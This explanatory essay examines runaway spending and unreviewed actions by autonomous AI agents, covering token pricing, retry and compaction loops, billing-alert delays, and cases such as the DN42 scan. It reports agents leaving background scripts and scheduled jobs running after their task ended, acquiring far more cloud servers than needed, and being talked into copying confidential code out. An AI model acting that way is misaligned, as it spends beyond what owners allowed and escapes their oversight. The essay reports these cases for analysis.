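# Runaway costs and unreviewed actions by autonomous AI agents in business

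## What agents are billed for and how their work reaches the outside

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a tool and reads the result. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, keep books and maintain servers, often with nobody checking each step. This saves labour, but an agent can run up a bill far larger than its owner meant to pay. It can also send, publish, pay or change something that a person would have stopped.

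*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a case from the security firm Mandiant in which a company's accounting agent got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved. The agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other programs in under an hour. The cloud charges were about $50,000, or a little over $3 a call, and the loop also disrupted business transactions that were under way.

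People use the word "agent" loosely. In *Building effective agents*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand and the model fills them in, whereas in an agent the model picks the steps as it goes. The programmer Willison says more briefly that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The distinction matters to anyone paying the bill because they can count and price the steps of a fixed workflow before it starts, but can't know how many steps an agent will take until it stops. Anthropic warns that this freedom brings higher costs and errors that may compound.

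### An agent that chases unpaid invoices

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to find invoices that are more than 30 days late and remind the customers. Accounting Today reported that Intuit, which makes the QuickBooks bookkeeping software, had introduced such an agent, which predicts late payments, tracks invoices, and creates and sends reminders. On the product's current page, *Payments AI*, Intuit promises payment four days sooner on average. The firm and the figures below are invented, but the mechanism is ordinary.

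A run is one continuous piece of work by an agent, from receiving a task to stopping. Each run repeats the same cycle, which Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* and OpenAI's *Running agents* describe in nearly the same way. The agent's software sends the model its instructions, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model's answer may contain a tool call, which is a request to another program, such as "fetch the open invoices" or "send this email". The agent's software carries out the call, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The run ends when the model answers without a tool call.

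The invoice agent first requests the open invoices from the ledger. It reads them, finds a joinery that owes $4,200 and is 41 days late, and saves a draft reminder in its own workspace. It sends the draft through the firm's mail system and then checks the inbox, where the joinery has already replied that it paid last week and given the bank reference. The payment had arrived, but nobody had matched it to the invoice. The agent writes a closing note for the accounts department and stops.

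Model companies measure and bill this work in tokens, chunks of text that are often only part of a word. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* gives $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written for Claude Opus 5.5, and twice that for the stronger Claude Fable 5.2. It puts a 100-kilobyte document at about 25,000 tokens. If the ledger export is that size, and the instructions and emails are of ordinary length, the run on Opus 5.5 looks like this:

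| Step | What the agent does | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost | Effect outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests the open invoices | 2,000 | 100 | 1.0 cents | None |
| 2 | Reads them, drafts a reminder | 27,100 | 400 | 11.6 cents | None |
| 3 | Sends the reminder | 27,500 | 100 | 11.2 cents | A customer gets a demand for money |
| 4 | Checks the inbox | 27,600 | 100 | 11.2 cents | None |
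| 5 | Reads the reply, writes a note | 28,000 | 200 | 11.6 cents | None |

The total is about 47 cents. Every step costs money, including the steps that achieve nothing. One of the five steps changed something outside the firm that the agent cannot take back, and it cost no more than the steps around it. Such an action is an external output, which means anything an agent does that takes effect outside its own workspace, such as a message, a post, a payment or a change to a live system.

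Nearly all of the 47 cents pays for the text the model receives at each step, called its context. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program sends it the ledger again at steps 3, 4 and 5. This resending is also why costs can grow faster than the number of steps. Anthropic discounts repeated text, and on Opus 5.5 a token read from a stored copy costs a twentieth of the usual price. With that discount the run would cost about 17 cents, provided the joinery replies before the standard stored copy expires, which happens after five minutes.

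Contexts have a maximum size. If the agent went on to chase 300 customers in one run, the record would approach the limit, and the program would replace the older part with a summary. This step, called compaction, loses information, and Anthropic warns that this may include specific instructions from early in a run. An opening remark such as "leave the joinery alone, we are renegotiating their contract" could be lost this way. Anthropic advises keeping lasting rules in a separate file, which the program sends with every request.

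### Credentials and approval

To do any of this, the agent needs credentials, which are keys or logins that give it certain rights in a system. The invoice agent has one for the model, one for the ledger and one for the mailbox. If the ledger login is read-only, the agent can do little damage with it. The mailbox login lets the agent write to anybody in the firm's name, and every use of the model key adds to a bill.

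The firm could put an approval step between steps 2 and 3, where an action waits until a person allows it. In OpenAI's design, the run pauses there and later resumes from the same state. Someone in accounts would see the draft, and might remember the bank transfer and delete the draft.

Whether that pause happens depends on settings. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents lets a developer name tools that run without asking, block others, and choose a general mode for the rest. Under the default mode, a tool that no rule covers needs permission, and the toolkit refuses the call if the developer hasn't built a way to ask for it. The model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. Once the firm permits the email tool, the agent can send all later emails without anyone reading them first.

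By default, an agent built with the same toolkit needs permission to send an email but can keep spending without it. Developers can set a maximum number of steps and a maximum cost in dollars, but Anthropic lists the default for both as "No limit". It recommends setting a budget for agents in real use.

Outsiders can't easily measure how often agents take actions that cannot be undone, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on one large sample. The company had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval.

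These figures are much less reassuring for office work than for the average tool call. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files all day without affecting anything outside. Sales, finance and customer service each made up a few percent at most. In the invoice run, one tool call in four is irreversible. Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions. Claude also judged from the calls and their context, so it could have missed a review done later in a customer's own systems.

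### What the money goes on, and who gets the bill

Model tokens are the cost people think of first. The model company charges the account the API key belongs to, regardless of who set the task. A firm can also buy Claude through Amazon's or Microsoft's online marketplace, in which case the month's use appears as a single line on its cloud bill, payable afterwards. OpenAI also charges for automations and delegated workers by the tokens they use. If Anthropic hosts the agent as well, it adds 8 cents for each hour of running time, but doesn't charge for time spent waiting for a reply or confirmation.

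Agents' bills are usually small. Anthropic's worked example, an hour of coding with Opus 5.5, comes to 58 cents. But businesses know only the price of a token in advance, not how many tokens a task will use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding tasks done by agents used on average 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical reasoning task answered in a single round. The most expensive runs on a given problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest.

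Other measurements of that spread differ widely. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which two identical runs could differ thirtyfold, yet its own reruns varied by a factor of only 1.34. These results are compatible because the thirtyfold difference is a possible extreme, while the smaller figures are typical. A budget has to allow for the extreme. All of these measurements come from coding, and a short job like the invoice run probably varies less.

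Customers also pay for the data services their agents use. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches. OpenAI charges the same for its standard search and $2.50 per 1,000 searches of stored files. Search results also enter the context, so on Claude the customer pays for them again as tokens at later steps. If the invoice agent looked up each late payer with a credit agency, the agency would bill for that separately.

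Cloud servers can cost far more than the model that orders them. At the low end, OpenAI rents out small computing environments for between 3 cents and $1.92 per 20 minutes. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a much larger bill from May 2026. An operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyists' network. The agent rented five large servers with supporting equipment, then duplicated them by repeating the set-up several times. A day later Amazon charged the operator's card $6,531.30, which it later reduced to $1,894. People in the DN42 community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job. A limit on model tokens would not have prevented the bill, because Amazon was charging for machines.

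Finally, an agent with a payment card or a supplier login can buy things such as stock, advertising and subscriptions. The seller charges the card as it would for any customer. Each purchase or trade both costs money and has an effect outside the business. A group of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit was among the most autonomous uses in Anthropic's sample, although the company could not tell whether the trades were real.

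### What the two failures have in common

The firm owes money for tokens as soon as the model has processed them, and for a server from the moment Amazon starts it. The joinery has its reminder once the mail system accepts the message. People often miss the moment when these actions take effect, which comes before anyone has checked them against how much the firm meant to spend or whom it meant to write to.

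Safeguards differ in whether they can stop an agent's spending or actions. An alert gives notice that spending has passed a threshold but does not stop it. A hard cap blocks further spending once the total reaches a limit. An approval step works roughly like a hard cap for a single action, except that a person, rather than a preset limit, determines whether the action goes ahead.

The failures often share a cause as well. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 confirmed budget overruns from 2023 to 2026 and describes overruns as often the financial result of an earlier fault. For instance, an agent may repeat a tool call until it succeeds, or keep re-entering its own subtasks with no condition for stopping. Because the catalog includes only cases that did overrun, it shows that this keeps happening but not how often. A loop like this runs up a bill if the repeated tool is a search engine, and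 sends the joinery the same reminder forty times if it is the mail system.

Security specialists call much of this "unbounded consumption", meaning that an application lacks proper controls on the resources it uses. The software-security organisation OWASP moved that risk from tenth to sixth place in its 2026 list for language-model applications, according to SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*. The term also covers deliberate attacks, so it is too broad for the cases here.

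A large bill isn't a failure if the company planned it, and Anthropic offers its biggest business customers spending controls and incentives for committing to a level of spending in advance. With theft, an outsider does the spending. Criminals with stolen AI access have run up more than $100,000 in a day at a victim's expense, and up to $1 million in some attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. An attacker can also steer a company's own agent. Mandiant's testers persuaded an internal assistant to use its legitimate permissions to copy confidential code to an outside account.

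## How costs compound: retries, re-sent text and agents that trigger each other

The invoice agent's run cost 47 cents because it stopped after five steps. If it had continued, each step would have cost more than the last because the record kept growing. Many surprise bills come from a run that takes far more steps than anyone expected. Others come from agents that trigger each other or leave something running after they stop.

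### The price of sending everything again

Let c be the number of tokens in the context at the first step: the instructions, the list of tools and the task. Let d be the number that each step adds, which is the model's answer plus whatever the tool returned. The model reads c tokens at step 1, c + d at step 2, c + 2d at step 3, and so on. Over n steps the total is

n·c + d·n(n − 1)/2

The first part is the starting text, which the software sends n times. The second part is the record. The model rereads the d tokens from step 1 at all n − 1 later steps, the tokens from step 2 at n − 2 steps, and so on down to zero for the last step. These counts add up to n(n − 1)/2.

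Suppose c is 10,000 and d is 2,000. Ten steps then use 100,000 + 90,000 = 190,000 tokens. A hundred steps use 1,000,000 + 9,900,000, or 10.9 million, so ten times the steps take 57 times the tokens. The two parts are equal at 11 steps, and after that the record accounts for most of the tokens. As runs get longer, doubling the number of steps comes closer to quadrupling the tokens used.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, the model's reading costs $1.52 for ten steps and $87.20 for a hundred. Writing 500 tokens at each step would add only $2 to the hundred-step run.

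Token use grows less evenly in real runs than in the formula, because one tool may return a line and the next a whole file. A file also costs more the earlier an agent opens it. An agent that opens a 25,000-token document at step 5 of 100 sends it to the model 95 times, which comes to about 2.4 million tokens and $19. If the agent opens the same document at step 99, it sends it once, for 20 cents.

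### What stored copies and compaction save

Few companies should be paying $87 for such a run, because the discount for reading stored text is even larger on Fable 5.2 than on Opus 5.5. Reading from storage costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the usual price. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), an August rate card that predates Fable 5.2, lists storing text for five minutes at 1.25 times the usual price on every model. At that ratio, storing text would cost $10 per million tokens on Fable 5.2. The hundred-step run would then store 208,000 tokens once each and read the other 10.7 million from storage, for a total of $4.22.

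Compaction saves money by shortening what the software sends. The table assumes that the program replaces the record with a 5,000-token summary every 20 steps. It includes the cost of writing the summaries but not the cost of the model's other writing.

| Steps | Tokens read without compaction | Everything at full price | Compaction, no stored copies | Stored copies, no compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
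| 10 | 190,000 | $1.52 | $1.52 | $0.31 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $87 | $29 | $4.22 |
| 400 | 163.6 million | $1,309 | $120 | $41 |

With compaction, another 20 steps cost about $6 however long the run has lasted. Using stored copies is much cheaper at all these lengths, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps, rising almost tenfold between 100 steps and 400. Using both brings the cost of a 100-step run down to about $3.70. At these prices, compaction is mostly a way to stay within the context limit, and the saving is a minor benefit.

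Discounts this deep are new. Anthropic cut the price of re-reading text by 75% when it released Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On the earlier Fable 5, the hundred steps would have cost $13.29 even with stored copies. They would cost the same at the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also doubles its rates for reading and storing once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, which this run would do at step 133 if it continued.

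The discount also depends on timing. If the agent waits six minutes for a slow tool just before step 100, the five-minute copy expires and the software has to store all 208,000 tokens again. That delay costs about $2, half as much as the whole run. If an agent woke every ten minutes to check on something, the copy would expire before each step, and its hundred steps would cost $109, more than with no stored copies. Anthropic offers copies that last an hour, at twice the ordinary price of reading the text.

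When reading is cheap, the text a model writes makes up more of the bill. Some models write out long reasoning that the customer never sees but still pays for. In *Token Budgets*, independent researcher Sajjad Khan puts this hidden text at 5 to 50 times the visible amount. Even five times would add $10 to the hundred-step run, more than twice the cost of all its reading.

Most runs are too short for any of this to cause problems. SyFI TraceLab, a collection of coding-agent sessions hosted at the University of Washington, includes 5,319 sessions with Claude and 2,739 with OpenAI's Codex. Only 4.4% of the Claude sessions and 17.4% of the Codex sessions had at least one compaction. But among the Codex sessions that had any, the top 1% had 37 or more. Most compactions happened mid-task, after a tool returned its result, without a person asking for anything.

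### What went wrong in Khan's catalog

Khan's 63 confirmed overruns are part of a catalog of 110 entries published in June 2026. The rest are 28 cases where a project's maintainers acknowledged that a spending limit was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a limit, and 5 borderline cases.

Khan found them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The projects were popular frameworks (ready-made software for building agents) that had either a setting for budgets or token limits, or a complaint about runaway costs. Khan searched their fault reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. In a rougher check on 20 projects chosen by popularity alone, Khan found similar reports in 12. The main mechanisms appeared there too, so they probably don't just reflect the search words.

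Khan sorted the entries into eight mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No working spending limit in the framework | 12 | 6 |
| An agent handing work to several others | 11 | 6 |
| Settings lost on the way to the model company | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

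These counts cover all 110 entries, so the 27 entries for retry loops don't necessarily represent 27 people who received a bill. Sorting the entries also took judgment. A second person sorted them independently, and the two agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.44 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). They agreed well on poor cost visibility (0.78) and fairly well on media (0.65), but many entries in the other categories fitted more than one. For instance, one user wanted to turn off retries after a timeout, but the framework ignored the setting, so the entry fits both retry loops and lost settings. It's reasonable to conclude that retry loops are common among the reported failures, but not that they are exactly twice as common as growing contexts.

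Most of the losses are small. The largest in the catalog, reported by one user, is about $2,150 and accounts for much of the total. Maintainers often fixed these faults within days, but Khan found no case in which anyone had caught an overrun before it cost a user money.

### Loops inside one run

Retrying is often the right response to a failure, because a server may be busy for a moment and respond the second time. Retries become a problem when the cause is permanent, such as a customer number that doesn't exist or a tool the agent isn't allowed to use.

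Retries happen at two levels. The agent's software may repeat a failed request without involving the model, and each attempt costs about the same as the first. The model may also try again after reading the error message, perhaps with slightly different wording. These retries cost more because every failed attempt is added to the record and makes the next one more expensive. In the example with 2,000 new tokens per step, an agent that gets stuck after step 10 and tries another 90 times spends $86 at full price on the failed attempts. Retries at the two levels also multiply. If the software makes three attempts for every tool call and the model makes the call five times, the outside service receives fifteen requests.

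Khan reproduced a retry loop from LangGraph, a framework for building agents, to test spending caps. The loop made eight calls and cost about half a cent. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour was also stuck in a loop. The two loops differ in the number of repeats and the price of each one, and a developer who sees the cheap loop in testing may not think of the expensive one.

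Agents can also get stuck rereading a file. In *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes the editor's built-in agent opening the same part of a file dozens or hundreds of times, until the user stopped it by hand. The software sent the whole accumulated context each time, which is how a harmless action like reading a file can become expensive. The post doesn't include the amount of the bill or the version number, so it is weak evidence about the size of the loss.

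Compaction can cause the same behaviour. A Codex user describes the cycle in *Codex agent stuck in infinite read/search loop ("Context automatically compacted") on macOS*. The agent reads files until the context is full, the program summarises the record, and the summary loses what the agent had learned. The agent then rereads the files, fills the context again and never makes the edit. Someone who replied called such losses quite common and counted 993 open reports in Codex's issue tracker that matched the word "compact", though many of those are surely about something else.

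In a costlier case, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days on what Khan calls a compaction loop. The maintainers released a fix two days after the report. A second entry in the catalog describes the same pattern, and its discussion cites at least ten more reports from August to December 2025.

A loop like this can occur when a large file or tool result fills the context again right after each summary. Each round then adds the cost of reading the full context and writing a new summary, without advancing the task. Claude Code now stops with an error when this happens several times in a row. Anthropic calls it "thrashing" and advises users to have the agent read the large file in smaller pieces.

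Developers could avoid some of this cost by cutting long records more aggressively. The maintainers of smolagents, another framework, decided against shortening the record of earlier steps because doing so would introduce errors that nobody would notice. Whether avoiding those errors is worth the higher cost depends on the work. For an agent that sends invoices, a forgotten instruction may well cost more than the tokens.

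### One oversized step

A run can also become expensive in a single step, without any loop, if a tool returns far more text than the developer expected or a file reaches the model in the wrong form.

Images are the clearest case. Software often turns an image into a long string of letters and digits to send it as text. If a program labels the string as an image, the model company decodes it and charges a small amount. Without the label, the model receives the string as ordinary text. In *Unexpectedly Large Token Count for Image Analysis Using GPT-4 API*, an older forum post, a user's one-megabyte picture became 1.4 million characters and about 350,000 tokens. The same picture had used 85 tokens when the user sent a link to it. A reply pointed out the mistake, and labelling the image properly fixed it.

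Khan's catalog has a similar entry from LangChain, a framework related to LangGraph. One image produced a request of 254,201 tokens, about 31 times what the model could accept. The user avoided a large charge only because the request exceeded the small model's limit and failed. A model with a bigger context would have accepted the text. On Fable 5.2, the request would cost about $2 at full price, and the text would stay in the record, so the agent would send it again at every later step.

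Business systems produce the same problem without any images. A post on Oracle A-Team, a blog by engineers at the software company, describes a trial project in which a query to a business database returned all the available data. The developers passed the entire result to the model, and the request failed because it contained 1,245,073 tokens against a limit of 272,000. Here too the error was lucky in a sense, because a result of 250,000 tokens would have gone through and nobody would have had a reason to look at it. Anthropic lets developers limit how many tokens its web-page tool can add to the context. Developers can similarly limit a database tool by having it request only the fields the agent needs.

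The largest single call in Khan's catalog used up to two million tokens. It came from Mastra, another framework, and was made by a second model that observed the agent's work. During runs with many tool calls, this second model received an enormous amount of text. One such call would cost $16 at Fable 5.2's full price. A firm that adds a model to monitor its agents has to budget for that model too, because it may read everything the agent reads.

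### Agents that wake one another

An agent can also start other agents, and the bill then depends on how many it starts. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. If each of a thousand subagents starts with a 10,000-token context and takes ten steps, together they read 190 million tokens, which costs $1,520 at full price or about $310 with stored copies.

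Dividing work among subagents can reduce the number of tokens read, because each subagent carries only its own short record. Ten separate runs of ten steps read 1.9 million tokens, while one run of a hundred steps reads 10.9 million. Dividing work is risky, though, because an agent decides how many subagents to start, and they spend at the same time. They may all check a shared budget before any of them has recorded its spending. In one of Khan's tests, three agents each found enough money left and went ahead, though the budget covered only two of them.

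Agents that answer messages can keep triggering each other without anybody planning it. Whether the exchange stops depends on how many new messages each message leads to on average. If that number is below one, the exchange dies out. If it is exactly one, as when two agents are each instructed to answer the other, the exchange goes on indefinitely. If it is above one, the exchange grows. For example, if five agents share a channel and each answers everything the others write, one message brings 4 replies, then 16, then 64. All of these messages also enter the agents' contexts, so each reply costs more than the last.

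The journalist Evan Ratliff had this problem at HurumoAI, a company he had staffed with AI agents. After he joked about an offsite, the agents exchanged about 150 messages on the subject and used up $30 of credit, or about 20 cents a message. Ratliff asked them to stop, but their software started a run whenever a message arrived, so his requests set off more replies. The reliable way to end such an exchange is to switch off the trigger or the agents themselves. The same arrangement with larger contexts and a bill at the end of the month could cost far more.

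Researchers have also produced loops like this on purpose. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran several agents for two weeks on separate virtual machines, with email accounts, a chat server and broad rights to run commands. Twenty researchers then tried to make them fail. A false alarm gave them the idea of testing for loops. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, so their owner took one down. It turned out that a person had been keeping the conversation going by joining in every few messages.

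The team then made four deliberate attempts to start a loop, with mixed results. In the first, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until it found no new changes. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped. In the second, Ash had to write the time of each check into the file it was watching, so every check caused a new change. Ash didn't loop itself, but it handed the job to two background scripts that had no end condition.

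For the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison. After about six minutes, Flux recognized its mistake and ended the conversation.

Only the fourth attempt produced a lasting exchange. A researcher told Ash and Flux to answer every message from each other with their thoughts and a further question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They also took up a project nobody had given them, a set of rules for coordinating agents.

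Shapira and colleagues conclude that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing. That seems too strong, at least for the first, in which the agent sensibly stopped after three minutes. Even the nine-day exchange was cheap. If the 60,000 tokens include everything the models read, it used less than a third as many as the ten-step run in the example, and would have cost at most $2.40 at Fable 5.2's prices. The instruction also came close to explicitly asking for a loop. The experiment is better evidence that two agents instructed to keep answering each other may go on for days. In this case, the owner ended the exchange. The cost of such an exchange depends on how fast the agents write and how much they re-read.

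### Work that outlives the run

The two scripts from the second attempt kept running after Ash announced that the setup was complete. When a researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop. It then offered to build a larger version and left the existing scripts running. During the nine-day exchange, Flux also created a scheduled job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

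A script that only checks a file costs almost nothing to run, but waking an agent on a schedule sends the whole context to the model each time, even if there is nothing to do. The agents in the experiment ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that by default wakes an agent every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, to go through a checklist. With a context of 10,000 tokens, reading it would cost $3.84 a day on Fable 5.2, or about $115 a month. Storing the context for five minutes wouldn't reduce this, because the copy would expire before the next waking. With a context of 100,000 tokens, the monthly cost would be about $1,150. The scheduled jobs in the experiment often failed to start, which may have kept token use down.

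Rented machines keep costing money in the same way, as the DN42 operator learned from Amazon, and so can programs that an agent writes. In June 2026 a user of Google AI Studio Build, an agent that writes applications on request, reported such a case in a forum post, *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio*. The agent had written a web application that called Gemini, Google's paid model service, in a loop whose exit condition, according to the user, was never met. The user ran the code as delivered, and it kept calling Gemini until the user managed to stop it. Google's billing support said it could not handle the dispute and sent the user to the forum to ask for a refund.

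The post doesn't give the size of the bill, and the diagnosis is the user's own. But even a one-cent call, repeated every second, costs $864 a day. A limit on the agent's steps would not have prevented this, because the agent had finished its work and the calls came from an ordinary program using the customer's account.

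## Why large bills are noticed late

The application from Google AI Studio kept costing its owner money until somebody stopped it. The same holds for any runaway agent, and the size of the damage follows from a simple relation:

loss = spending rate × (time until someone notices + time to stop it)

The spending rate is the dollars charged per hour beyond what the owner meant to pay. The time to stop runs until the charges end, which may be well after the agent has stopped.

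Suppose an agent gets stuck in a slow loop at six on a Friday evening and spends $20 an hour. Nobody opens the spending dashboard until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later, when the loop has cost $1,260. Finding and ending the run takes another half hour and costs $10 more. Checking the dashboard at nine on Saturday morning would have saved $960, while ending the run faster on Monday would have saved at most $10.

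The time it takes to stop an agent matters far more when the loop is fast. The accounting agent in Mandiant's case spent about $50,000 in under an hour, or at least $830 a minute. If an alert had gone out after five minutes, the loop would already have cost about $4,200. If the person on duty had then taken 25 minutes to find the right login and shut the agent off, the loop would have cost nearly $21,000 more.

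The relation assumes a steady rate of spending, but real rates often climb. An agent that starts another $10-an-hour server every hour has spent $210 after six hours and $780 after twelve, nearly four times as much in twice the time.

### Why the cost shows up after the action

Cloud providers keep separate records of what customers do and what they owe. Amazon Web Services (AWS) records requests in a log called CloudTrail, typically within five minutes, showing who made each request and what they asked for. The price appears in the billing system up to 24 hours later.

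Spending alerts depend on billing data, so they are late too. AWS Budgets, which lets customers set spending thresholds, updates at most three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. AWS warns that costs may pass the threshold before the alert is sent and may keep rising afterwards. Cost Anomaly Detection, which uses machine learning to look for unusual spending, also runs about three times a day, and AWS says detection can take up to 24 hours.

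The table gives the cost of each delay for the two loops above, before anyone has started to stop them.

| What tells the owner | Delay | Loop at $20 an hour | Loop at $50,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on the activity log | 5 minutes | $1.67 | $4,167 |
| Budget alert | 12 hours | $240 | $600,000 |
| Anomaly alert at its slowest | 24 hours | $480 | $1.2 million |

The two largest figures are calculated, and actual spending would probably stop short of them because the card would be declined or a quota reached. They still show why a spending alert is a reasonable safeguard against the slow loop but nearly useless against the fast one.

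Spending alerts have other gaps. AWS sends an alert on actual spending only once per budget period, when the total first reaches the threshold, so a person who misses the email on the third of the month doesn't get another that month. Alerts based on a forecast need about five weeks of usage data. Anomaly detection needs ten days of history for a service the customer has just started using. If an agent chooses a new service itself, anomaly detection doesn't cover that service at first, when the owner knows least about what it costs.

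A budget can also trigger an action, such as removing permission to start more machines, but the action depends on the same late data. Charges may continue even after an action shuts down a server. If the customer uses Auto Scaling, a feature that keeps a set number of servers running, it restarts or replaces the server unless a second action removes its permission to do so.

A customer can avoid the billing delay by setting up an alert on the activity log beforehand, such as a message whenever anyone starts a large server. By default, though, the log leaves out some very frequent actions, such as running a small hosted program. Planned servers also trigger the alert, not just mistaken ones. It would work very well for a hobbyist who never rents large machines, but a company that starts hundreds a day would soon ignore it. AWS sells an addition to CloudTrail that establishes the usual volume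 of requests and reports departures from it. AWS suggests using it to catch a script stuck in a loop, which it says customers often don't notice until the month-end bill. The $20-an-hour loop would add $14,400 to that bill if it ran for a 30-day month.

Thieves benefit from the same delay. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers stole its access keys. The cause was theft rather than a malfunctioning AI agent, but the owners were just as badly placed to notice the charges.

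### The agent that scanned DN42

In the DN42 case, strangers noticed the agent well before its owner noticed the bill. Lan Tian gives the fullest account in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). On 9 May 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 opened a request on the site where DN42's volunteers keep their records. It introduced itself as a friendly AI agent and asked the administrators to register it so that it could connect to the network and index it. It said it had until the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

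The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and closed the request. In their chat channel, some worried that an index would mean probing everyone's machines. One said that an agent given this much freedom still needed a person to supervise it.

The agent then planned a scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed, so its five servers were large, with 48 virtual processors each. CloudTrail normally takes only minutes to record a request to start a server, and it normally records repeated set-ups like those that duplicated these servers just as quickly.

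The operator stopped the agent after about 24 hours, writing that the cost was too high and that the card had many charges on it. The operator had apparently not been watching the log or the spending, so the card charges were the first warning. About an hour after the agent was stopped, an email to the network's mailing list reported the $6,531.30 bill and asked for donations. AWS reduced the bill to $1,894 and absorbed the other $4,637.

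The agent spent an average of about $272 an hour over the 24 hours. A budget alert after 12 hours would have come when roughly half the money was gone. If there had been an alert on the first large server, and shutting everything down had taken 15 minutes, the loss at that average rate would have been about $90. It would probably have been less, because the duplicates came later.

The evidence for this well-known case is limited. Kelly notes on the blog of the software vendor Waxell that the original request is behind a login and the email is missing from the public archive, so the figures rest on Lan Tian's account and on what the operator chose to report. One volunteer suspected a scam from the first message, and the later appeal for donations gives some reason for caution. The volunteers may also have increased the bill, as Lan Tian's post has sections headed "Gaslighting the AI Agent"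 and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (egress is outgoing data, which AWS charges for). None of this affects the point about delay, because the operator would have been just as late to notice a bill inflated by pranksters.

The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might well have chosen a smaller server, but it would not have reported the cost to the operator any sooner unless someone had instructed it to check.

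### The $30,000 that anomaly detection missed

In May 2026 The Register reported a bill of about $30,000 on Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use models from several companies. Unlike the DN42 case, this one involved a tool meant to catch unusual spending, AWS's anomaly detection, which gave no warning.

The likely reason is how AWS classified the charges. Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock counted as third-party products sold through the AWS Marketplace, and appeared on the bill under the name "Anthropic, PBC". Anomaly detection covered a customer's servers, storage and databases but excluded Marketplace products, including Claude, which could easily be the fastest-growing cost for a company running agents. AWS stated the exclusion in its user guide and told customers to set a budget for these charges instead. A customer who hadn't read that note would have had good reason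 to think that no alert meant normal spending.

On 19 August 2026 AWS (2026) extended anomaly detection to Claude and other outside companies' models on Bedrock, with no set-up required. This closed the gap in coverage but left the delay of up to a day. In December AWS began to address the delay with a new service called Bedrock Gateway. According to Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, it shows spending within minutes, by model and by user or application. It can also enforce a hard cap by refusing requests once a budget runs out. It covers only requests to models, not rented servers like those in the DN42 case.

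### A balance that refilled itself

Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, was at dinner when he checked his AI usage dashboard and found that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost $1,000. As Lichtenberg reported in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (2026), Jenkins was paying from a prepaid balance, and the system automatically charged his card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out.

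A prepaid balance normally protects well against runaway costs, because the work stops when the balance runs out. Automatic refilling removes that protection and leaves only a series of card charges to notice. If each refill is $1,000, an agent spending $20 an hour triggers one every 50 hours, so a person might see one charge in a weekend. At the rate Mandiant's accounting agent spent money, the card would be charged every 72 seconds.

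Many Maxio employees need approval to continue once they reach a spending limit, but Jenkins had no limit, and he ranked near the top of the company's internal list of AI spenders. The dashboard showed the correct figure throughout, but he saw it only when he happened to open it, after the card had been charged. Jenkins complained that Claude has no refund or dispute button.

This was only partly a case of a runaway agent. Jenkins blamed the agent's mistakes for much of the waste, but also his own habit of approving one suggestion after another until the project had drifted in a direction he didn't want. He has since moved simple tasks to cheaper models and adopted a tool that makes the model answer in terse sentences, which he estimates cuts token use by 70%. These measures slow the spending but don't help anyone notice it sooner, and a loop that ran three times as long would cancel most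 of that saving.

### Overruns that last for months

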